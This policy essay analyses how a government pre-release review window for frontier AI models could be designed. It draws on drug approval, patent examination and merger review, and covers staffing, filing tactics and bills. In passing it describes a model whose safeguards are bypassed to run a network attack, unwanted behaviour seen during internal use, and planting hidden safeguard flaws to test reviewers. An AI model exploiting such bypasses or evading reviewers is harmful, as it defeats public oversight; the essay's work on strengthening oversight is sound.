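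Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, replied that these were "not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. That is true, but so is the lower figure, and it rests on worse data. A better defence of the fee law is that the FDA might well have approved Vioxx without it, some months later. In that case, the law caused at most the harm done in those extra months. The Vioxx figures show that one mistake about a widely used product can cancel years of gains from faster review, but not that a slower review would have caught the mistake.

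For AI, this makes *qH* very hard to estimate from experience. If most of the expected harm comes from a rare and very large failure, twenty reviews without a disaster would be weak evidence of how much harm to expect from the next. The benefits of speed also differ, because a patient waiting for a drug may have no other treatment, while someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one. During a month's delay, that user loses only the new model's advantage over the old one, which may be small for writing emails and large for medical research.

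### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The calculation also depends on whether reviewers with less time miss more. This is hard to test in drug and merger review, because difficult cases take longer. Patents provide a much cleaner test. Examiners at the US Patent Office decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, and spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The office gives them fewer hours each time they are promoted. For artificial intelligence patents, the time allowed per application falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest.

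Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications that the office finished with between 2002 and 2012. Because the study compares each examiner's work before and after promotion, the results aren't skewed by some examiners being stricter than others. Supervisors also assign applications largely at random, so a promoted examiner should not be getting easier ones.

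Examiners approved more applications after every promotion. Later estimates by the same researchers put the same examiner's approval rate about 19 percentage points higher at the highest grade than at the lowest, or about 10 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. The office approved 68 percent of applications overall. Promoted examiners also seemed to search less for earlier inventions, and they used the objection that takes longest to prepare, that an invention is obvious given several earlier ones, relatively less.

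To test whether higher approval rates reflected mistakes by examiners, Frakes and Wasserman compared the examiners' decisions with those of the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards and spend more on each application. Those two offices both approved 44 percent of the American patents whose owners had also applied to them. The rate was about 7 percentage points lower for patents from examiners at the highest grade than for patents from examiners at the lowest.

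Promotion also reduces the supervision examiners need at the top two steps, and they may take less care. But approvals rose at the earlier promotions too, where formal supervision stayed the same. They jumped when an examiner was promoted and eventually drifted down over years at the same grade. Growing experience or carelessness can't easily explain that pattern, and a shortage of time fits it best.

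In a briefing to congressional staff, the two professors estimated that doubling examination time would cut the approval rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). This estimate is less certain than their other findings because it predicts the effect of adding time from what happened when time was reduced.

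Examiners erred toward approval because US law presumes that an application is valid and requires them to approve it unless they find a reason to reject it. A reviewer of AI models under the present order is in much the same position, since the developer may release the model unless somebody finds a reason to object.

### Patent examiners at the end of a quota

Examiners also have to earn a set number of credits every two weeks. In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) studied first decisions on nearly 2 million applications and found that examiners finished almost half of these decisions on the last day of a quota period.

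This time the rushed examiners refused more applications, issuing what patent lawyers call "shotgun" rejections. The same examiner was about 10 percentage points less likely to approve an application at the first decision if that decision came on the last day, a large drop given that examiners approve only 11 percent of applications at that stage. A first rejection counts toward the quota and can be corrected in the next round, while an approval is final.

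Most of the errors did not last. The final approval rate for these applications was only 1.8 points lower than for others, and the resulting patents were almost as likely to win approval in Europe and Japan. But a first decision made on the last day added an average of 50 days to the whole examination, and Frakes and Wasserman calculate that such decisions may account for up to 17 percent of the growth in the office's backlog.

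They blame procrastination, partly because last-day decisions became 7 percentage points more common as soon as examiners began working from home. In later work they acknowledge that examiners might also leave the closest calls until last and reject them to gain time. Either way, examiners short of time chose the answer that was easiest for them. This let more bad patents through when the easiest answer was an approval, and made applicants wait longer when it was a provisional refusal. For AI reviewers, the easiest answer on day 29 may be to ask the developer informally to wait.

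The Patent Office later found a partial remedy. In 2011 it added bonuses based on how many days examiners took on average, so they gained by finishing each case sooner. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, report that last-day decisions fell by about half and the extra rejections on those days almost disappeared. To measure the overall effect, they compared senior examiners, who control when they get credit, with junior ones, who must wait for a supervisor. Examinations became shorter, and decisions agreed with those of the European office as often as before.

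Patent examiners always have more applications waiting, so they can spread their work evenly. An AI testing team may have nothing to review one month and three models the next. A bonus for speed would do little to fix that uneven workload, and it could be dangerous if the quickest way to earn it was to skip a test.

### Using staff instead of days

Daniel Carpenter, whose research linked drug safety problems to approvals near the deadline, told the Harvard Gazette that safety might improve if the FDA relied less on deadline pressure and more on "stable growth in FDA resources" (*FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*). He did not want to abolish the deadlines. His earlier finding that drug reviews became shorter as the agency added staff supports the idea that an agency with more staff needs less time for each review.

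Steady hiring matters because new reviewers take time to become useful. An agency that hires in a hurry after a scandal has to use its experienced reviewers to train the new ones, and may be slower for a while.

Because some AI experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, doubling the staff will usually less than double *r*. Depending on what is holding up the work, spending on computing or on an outside laboratory's specialists may help more than hiring another general tester.

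The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that an agency can hire most of its engineers in the early years, because a test can be reused for many years once it is built. That seems too hopeful for the most capable models, which can become too capable for existing tests to measure, as Mythos 5 did with METR's hardest software tasks. An agency reviewing the leading models will need people to keep building tests as well as people to run them.

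### How many reviewer-days each model gets

CAISI has about 30 staff and about $15 million to spend this year, including a loan from a government technology fund, according to Transformer. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many people.

How much time this allows for each model depends on how many models there are. CAISSI has testing agreements with five developers. Assuming each releases a major model every four months, CAISSI would have 15 to review a year. A broad definition of a covered model could easily double that number. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen warned that too broad a definition would exhaust the few people able to do the work.

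Suppose also that each employee works 220 days a year and spends half of them on reviews before release. The other half would go to CAISSI's other work. NIST, the centre's parent institute, lists draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, advice on handling incidents, and work on Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The table applies these assumptions to each body and to two proposed budgets for CAISSI. The administration has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and the Institute for Progress thinks the centre needs $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. Staff numbers for those budgets are estimated from the institute's figure of about $350,000 a year for a technical employee and its allowances for overheads, contractors and computing. For the current $15 million budget, the same method gives 33 people, which is close to the actual number.

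| Body or budget | Money per year | Staff | Reviewer-days per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI now | About $15 million | About 30 | 220 |
| CAISSI, administration's 2027 request | $27 million | About 60 | 440 |
| CAISSI, Institute for Progress proposal | $84 million | About 185 | 1,360 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Almost $90 million | More than 90 | More than 660 |

A 30-day window contains about 21 working days, so 220 reviewer-days would occupy about ten people full time. Ten people could run established tests of hacking ability, but they would struggle to cover biology, chemistry, loss of control and the model's safeguards as well, because each needs different specialists. If three developers submitted models in the same month, CAISI would have about five people for each.

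The estimate of how many staff an $84 million budget would support may be too high. Britain's institute appears to have far fewer people for similar money, perhaps because it spends a larger share on computing and outside research. But the NSA and other agencies also take part in American reviews, so the government has more reviewers than CAISSI.

The EU's AI Office doesn't fit in the table because it has no review window. A sudden series of releases would give it a backlog of developers' reports, but no time limit would run out.

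Lengthening the window without hiring would do less than the formula suggests. Under the assumptions above, the 15 windows add up to 450 days a year, so CAISSI already has slightly more than one review under way on average. With a 90-day window it would have between three and four. Each review would last three times as long with about a third of the people, so each model would still get 220 reviewer-days. Longer reviews would still help with work that takes time however many people do it, such as recruiting volunteers for a trial or waiting for a developer's fix.

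### Who pays for the reviewers

Congress could pay for more reviewers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise money for it. The bill would raise the centre's budget to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, according to Transformer. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, but according to Transformer it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

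Developers could also pay fees for reviews, as drug companies do. If fees from 15 reviews a year had to cover the whole $84 million budget, each would be $5.6 million. At the hypothetical $20 million a day above, a developer would lose that much in less than seven hours of delay, so a fee that shortened its review by even one day would be worth paying.

The patent system shows how a fee can bias reviewers. The Patent Office collects some fees only when it grants a patent, so it can close a gap in its budget by granting more. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that research had found the office doing this when it was short of money. She recommended raising the examination fee to cover the full cost of examination and abolishing the fee for a granted patent. In a paper for the Hamilton Project, Frakes and Wasserman proposed a similar reform, along with more time for examiners and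 a limit on repeat applications.

An AI agency should likewise charge the same fee whether it clears a model, asks for changes or objects to the release. It also shouldn't depend on the industry's goodwill to renew the fees, since the FDA's fear of losing its fee programme was one reason its reviewers treated a performance goal as a deadline. Fees are harder to introduce while review is voluntary, because developers can avoid paying by declining to take part. Until review is mandatory, taxpayers will have to provide most of the money for more reviewers.

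## Writing the rules for a frontier AI review window and checking that they work

The rules for a frontier AI review window must specify which models are covered, what developers file, when the clock starts and stops, and what happens when time runs out. A weak rule on one point can undo a good rule on another. For example, a long window offers little protection if developers can easily keep their models out of review. Officials could adopt most of these rules by agreement with developers, but only Congress could make them compulsory, as Mark and Scher argue.

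### Which models to cover

A law can define a covered model by the amount of computing used to train it, by its abilities in tests, or by both. A computing threshold is easy to check, and a developer knows before training starts whether its model will cross it. But De Mooy points out that developers can plan their training to stay just under the threshold, that better algorithms get more from the same computing, and that a little extra training at the end can add abilities without crossing the threshold.

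The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) toward the total. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, so they would have no quick remedy if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal law with a threshold that starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth as much, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

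A capability test measures danger more directly, but officials can't tell which models need review without testing them first. Under the present order, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists article warns that no technical expert outside that process can catch an error. Officials could publish the threshold and still keep their tests secret. De Mooy notes that, for decades, export-control rules publicly specified which encryption key lengths they covered.

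Using both computing and capability measures would be better. A developer would notify officials when a model passed a published computing figure, and officials would run a short capability test to decide whether it needed a full review. They could also call in a model below that figure if they had written evidence that it was dangerous. Developers would lose some certainty, and testers would spend some time on models that turned out to be harmless.

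### What to file and which version to test

A complete filing would give testers access to the model with and without its safeguards. It would also include the developer's own test results, a description of the safeguards and any known ways around them, the tools the developer plans to connect, and the planned release date. The list should be fixed, because officials who can always ask for one more item can postpone the start of the review indefinitely. But reviewers would sometimes find on day 10 that they needed something not on the list, and would have to rely on the developer's goodwill to get it.

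A senior employee should sign the filing. The FRONTIER Act has a useful rule that forbids developers to knowingly "convey a false impression" in their public reports about any subject the reports must cover. Applied to filings, the same rule would probably prohibit an omission like Merrell's silence about nerve damage.

The US Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in the previous Congress, would have required developers to run a government-designed evaluation themselves and send the results to officials for assessment. This saves reviewers time, but the results depend on how hard the developer tries to elicit the model's capabilities, and a developer that wants to launch has little reason to try hard.

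Officials also have to choose which version of the model to test. Testing an early version leaves more time for fixes than testing a near-final one, but the results are less likely to hold for the finished model. Reviewers could take both versions. The developer would hand over an early one during pre-filing talks, so that engineers could connect it to the reviewers' tests, and then freeze the release version on day 1. Officials would record the frozen model's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so they could later check that the public got the same model.

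The developer could still strengthen the safeguards during the review to fix a problem. If it trained the model further, it would have to tell the reviewers, who would repeat a fixed set of quick tests. With the model frozen, unrelated improvements may have to wait a month or more for the next version.

### Starting and stopping the clock

It is safer to start the review clock when a trial run of a test first succeeds on the model than when the developer files or officials accept the filing. Under a clock that starts at filing, a filing that testers cannot use may take up much of the window. Under one that starts at acceptance, officials can avoid missing deadlines by accepting filings late. Officials would have five working days after the filing to complete the trial run or list what was missing, and if they did neither, the clock would start anyway. Five days should be realistic, since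 CFIUS usually accepts formal notices faster than that. The agency would also record the date of first contact so that long pre-filing talks could not hide a delay.

Officials should be able to stop the clock only while a developer has not supplied a listed item or has not kept the testers' access working. They would name the missing item in writing, and the clock would resume the day it arrived. The developer could ask for one extension of up to 15 days, perhaps to finish a fix. Neither side could restart the review by refiling, because the case would keep its original start date, as it does in Britain. The drawback is that officials would have to decide some cases a few days before an important result came in.

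A lapse in government funding should not stop the clock, provided that Congress lets enough testers stay at work.

### A second stage and the default outcome

Thirty days is probably enough to run established tests but not to develop a new method. Congress could give every model a longer window, but harmless models would wait longer too. A second 30-day stage would confine most of the delay to doubtful models. The two stages would total 60 days, close to the 62 that the earlier formula gave for the highest stakes, though the formula's inputs were invented.

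Officials should be able to open the second stage if they have found a serious problem or have not finished specific tests. CFIUS rarely opened investigations when it had to find a likely threat first. But officials may also open the second stage out of habit, and more than half of CFIUS notices now go to investigation. Requiring a senior official to sign a short explanation and publishing how often officials open the second stage would each discourage this a little.

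The default outcome when time runs out is more controversial. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI ran out of time, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". OpenAI wants developers to remain responsible for the release decision and to publish the findings along with their response.

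In a commentary on the proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published under the same title, Khan (2026) objects that a rule granting automatic permission is weakest when the agency is busiest. If several developers launched models in the same month, some could be released with little testing. Khan suggests either funding the agency to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

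The second stage provides that extension. When this stage ended, a developer could release a closed model unless officials restricted it under a named law and gave reasons. An open model would need officials' explicit agreement. If the reviewers had not finished, officials would have to announce that. The extension helps with a busy month, but an agency that was short of staff all year would still let untested models through on day 60 unless it hired more people.

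### Changes after release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a new report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the model's weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune it. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. Anthropic proposes new documentation when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. OpenAI also wants clear thresholds, so that the review does not discourage small improvements to a model.

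A rule combining these ideas would have a developer run a fixed set of tests on every update and file again if the scores rose by more than a set amount. The developer would also file again if it weakened the safeguards, gave the model powerful new tools or planned to release the weights. Reviewers could examine only what had changed and finish in perhaps ten days.

Each update should be compared with the last version that officials reviewed. Suppose the limit is a rise of ten percentage points in the model's success rate on a hacking test, and a developer releases three updates that each add four points. Each update is below the limit compared with the version before it, but the third is 12 points above the last reviewed version, so it needs a review. Developers would have to pay for the tests for every update, and a model could still improve in ways the tests did not measure.

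### Filing tactics to expect

Developers can delay or avoid a review without breaking any rule. Two of the tactics below need little planning, because officials already encourage late submission and developers already use new models internally before release. Open models are already exempt, but the idea that a developer would open a model to escape review is a guess. The other three tactics are inferences from merger review and drug approval.

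| Tactic | Basis | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting so late that changes are costly | AI: officials ask for near-final models, according to Axios | Require notice and an early version four weeks before the clock starts | Developers reveal their plans sooner |
| Splitting one advance into several small releases | Inferred from mergers, where authorities assess related deals together | Compare each update with the last reviewed version | Tests for every update |
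| Staying just below the threshold | Inferred from mergers, which increased among deals too small to report | Spot checks, and a power to call in smaller models | Less certainty for developers |
| Releasing openly | AI: the exemption exists; its use as a tactic is inferred | Review the most capable open models too | Slows American open models but not Chinese ones |
| Filing before holidays or all at once | Inferred from the rush to file mergers before a new form and from December drug approvals | Let developers book start dates; leave the last week of December out of the count | Some launches wait for a place |
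| Using the model internally while it waits | AI: OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour in a model during internal use | Log and monitor internal use, and bar the riskiest uses until clearance | Slows the developer's own research |

The exemption for open models is hard to remove fairly. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said it was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer, so a rule for open models would mainly delay American ones. Yet Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that leaving open models out could itself help Chinese companies. Reviewing only the few open models that reach the capability threshold would limit the harm to American developers, but it would leave the Chinese models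 to other policies.

Letting developers book start dates would also require a safeguard, because a developer could reserve dates it did not need and make a rival wait. Requiring a deposit that developers lose if they cancel late would discourage this.

A model can cause harm through internal use before its public release. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to the model during the 30 days, but the reports don't make clear whether this includes the developer's own staff. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send officials a summary of the risks from internal use, normally at least every three months. A 30-day review could fall between two summaries, so the filing should also describe internal use.

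### One review as a calendar

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, plans to give a closed model called Alder to trusted partners on Wednesday 31 March 2027. It contacts officials on 1 February and gives them an early version. It files on 22 February, and a trial run succeeds by the end of that week. The review clock starts on Monday 1 March, so the day numbers of the review match the dates in March.

By day 15 the testers have finished their established tests and found nothing serious. They spend the next week looking for ways around Alder's safeguards. On day 24 one tester gets the model to carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network.

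| Day | Automatic clearance after 30 days | Two-stage clock |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (24 March) | Testers report the flaw to Larkfield | Testers report the flaw to Larkfield |
| 26 (26 March) | Officials ask Larkfield informally to wait | Officials open the second stage and list the tests they must repeat |
| 29 (29 March) | Larkfield delivers a fix | Larkfield delivers a fix |
| 30 (30 March) | The original attack no longer works; the window ends | The original attack no longer works; testing continues |
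| 31 (31 March) | Larkfield releases Alder to partners | Alder stays with the testers |
| 37 (6 April) | Partners are using the model | Testers find a variation of the attack that defeats the fix |
| 43 (12 April) | Nobody has looked for the variation | Larkfield delivers a better fix |
| 47 (16 April) | | The new fix holds, and officials clear the model |
| 50 (19 April) | | Larkfield releases Alder to partners |

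Automatic clearance leaves four working days after the finding to produce and test a fix. Larkfield could choose to wait, but it has promised its partners a date. It also gains by delivering the fix late, since testers then have less time to break it. Under the two-stage clock, a late fix delays Larkfield's release.

The second stage delays Larkfield by 19 days. At the invented figure of $20 million a day from the earlier calculation, the delay costs $380 million, so the stage is worthwhile only if the remaining flaw would have caused more than that in expected harm. If the first fix had worked, testers would still have needed perhaps a week to be reasonably sure of it, and most of that week would have been needless delay.

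If the tester had found the flaw on day 10, both clocks could have ended on day 30 with a working fix. Reviewers should therefore start testing safeguards as early as they can, even if the developer has not finished them.

### Alternatives to a fixed window

In the example, vetted partners use Alder first because they are less likely than the public to misuse it. Supporters of **staged release** argue that a small group of known users will discover problems that tests miss, while defenders get time to prepare. By August about 100 organisations had early access to frontier models, but De Mooy objects that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She fears that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will be left out. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that grants its own party early access to a model before an election and refuses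 the other party.

Liu's Federation of American Scientists article recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does. Staged release also needs an end date, because without one it effectively continues the review.

Another option is **continuous testing during development**. OpenAI argues that evaluations tied to a release may not show governments how capabilities develop over time, especially when a company uses its strongest models internally. It proposes regular outside assessments in addition to the review before release. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. But at the present pace, a developer could release and replace a model between two reports, so regular reporting works better alongside a review of each major model than as a substitute.

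The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed private assessor and give it access to unredacted records. The assessor would report at least every six months. It would lose its licence if models it had verified posed more than an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

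Private assessors could add expertise that the government lacks, and OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. Khan doubts that the country needs a new industry to assess about five developers. She thinks government testers could start sooner and would not depend on payments from the companies they judge. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers pick the most lenient assessor. It suggests that the government rate assessors and assign the best ones to developers at random.

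Anthropic's proposal also sets no fixed number of days. A government agency could act against a developer whose evaluator lacked enough time or access for a sound evaluation. This standard would allow more time for difficult models, but the agency and the developer would probably argue about what was enough, perhaps only after the release.

Others want **no compulsory review before release**. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that a government able to hold back a company's main product can demand almost anything in return. An administration might first ask for safeguards against hacking and later ask why a model disagrees with its policies. He cites China, where a light registration rule for algorithms became, in effect, a licence with political conditions. He proposes that developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release.

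His warning is a good reason to limit officials to a closed list of risks and to let developers appeal. It is a weaker reason to keep everything voluntary, because the government held back two companies' models in June without any review law. Without a compulsory review, the public would also depend more on lawsuits and emergency powers after something went wrong, and Khan notes that liability cannot undo a catastrophe.

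### Bills in Congress

Neither of the two main House bills of July 2026 would set a review window. Their time limits apply mainly to reports and emergency orders. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) on 23 July, and it went to committee that day. On the same day, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The table compares both bills with Romney's, which would have set a review period but lapsed with the previous Congress.

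| Bill | Review before release | Main time limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | None; the developer publishes a report by the time it deploys the model | An emergency order lapses after 45 days if provisional and 90 if final; officials need a fresh finding to renew a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None; officials can issue orders only after an incident | The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration; officials have 5 days to answer, and silence counts as refusal |
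| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act | Officials may review a model and prohibit its deployment | 90 days from acceptance of the developer's notice; 90 days for a second review; 90 days for an appeal to the Commerce Secretary |

Developers facing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have much more protection than Anthropic had in June. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Commerce Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials might be able to avoid these limits by giving another reason, such as export control.

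Neither bill would do much about the flaw in Alder. A FRONTIER Act order requires an imminent risk of a disaster involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a weakness in a safeguard may not qualify. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so officials would have to wait for an incident outside the laboratory. Their order would then stay in force while the company asked for reconsideration, and the bill sets no date for the order to expire.

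A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, comes closer to a compulsory review. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they comply with a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. If Congress wants a review window, it could combine a testing requirement like this one with the FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders. It could then add a start date, a second stage and a default outcome.

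### Checking whether the window works

The simplest measure of deadline bunching is the share of decisions made in the last three days of each stage. A high share would not show whether the bunching did any harm, since officials may finish their work early and announce the result late. Reviewers should therefore list their planned tests on day 1 and report how many they had completed when they decided. If they regularly finish everything by day 20, the window may be too long. If they regularly skip the last tests, the window is too short or the staff is too small.

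Officials should also count extensions, clock stops and withdrawn filings for each model. They should measure total elapsed time from first contact to the final decision, including every pause. In the Alder example, that total would be 74 days, although the clock had reached only day 47.

Problems found after release are closer to what the public cares about. An agency could compare models it cleared early with those it cleared in the last days of the window, taking into account the difficulty rating reviewers gave each model on the first day. But the number of models would be small. Suppose 20 percent of the early group and 40 percent of the late group later turn out to have a serious problem. Researchers would need about 80 models in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. At 15 reviews a year, that would take almost 11 years.

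Testing reviewers with planted flaws would give an answer much sooner. A separate team would build test models with hidden weaknesses, such as a safeguard that fails after a particular phrase, and mix them with models that have no planted flaw. Reviewers would not know which was which. If they found 15 of 20 planted flaws by day 14 and 19 by day 30, the results would match the discovery rate assumed in the earlier calculation. The margin of error would still be wide with 20 flaws, because finding 19 is consistent with a true success rate from about 75 percent to almost 100 percent.

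The models without planted flaws are needed to measure false alarms. Without them, a team could get a perfect score by objecting to every model. The experiment could also test the length of the window by randomly assigning similar teams 15, 30 or 60 days. Its main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would probably overstate how well reviewers find flaws. It would also take testers away from real reviews, and the agency would have to guard the test models carefully.

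Outsiders can check these measures only if the agency publishes enough data. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, with prompt public notice of any restriction. Romney's bill would have required yearly statistics on reviews and their outcomes, but only for Congress. Totals alone would hide the pauses and repeated filings that distort the CFIUS statistics, so the agency should publish a separate line for each model, with these items:

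- the dates of first contact, filing, the start of the clock and the decision
- each pause or extension, with the reason
- the number of tests planned and completed
- the outcome, including whether the reviewers had finished
- any serious problem that someone found later

The details of the tests and flaws could stay classified. With so few developers, readers could often guess which model a line described, so the agency might wait until six months after the model's release to publish that line. It should publish the results of the planted-flaw tests every year, including the false alarms. Under De Mooy's proposal, if the agency failed to report at all, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if the failures continued, the review programme would expire unless Congress renewed it.
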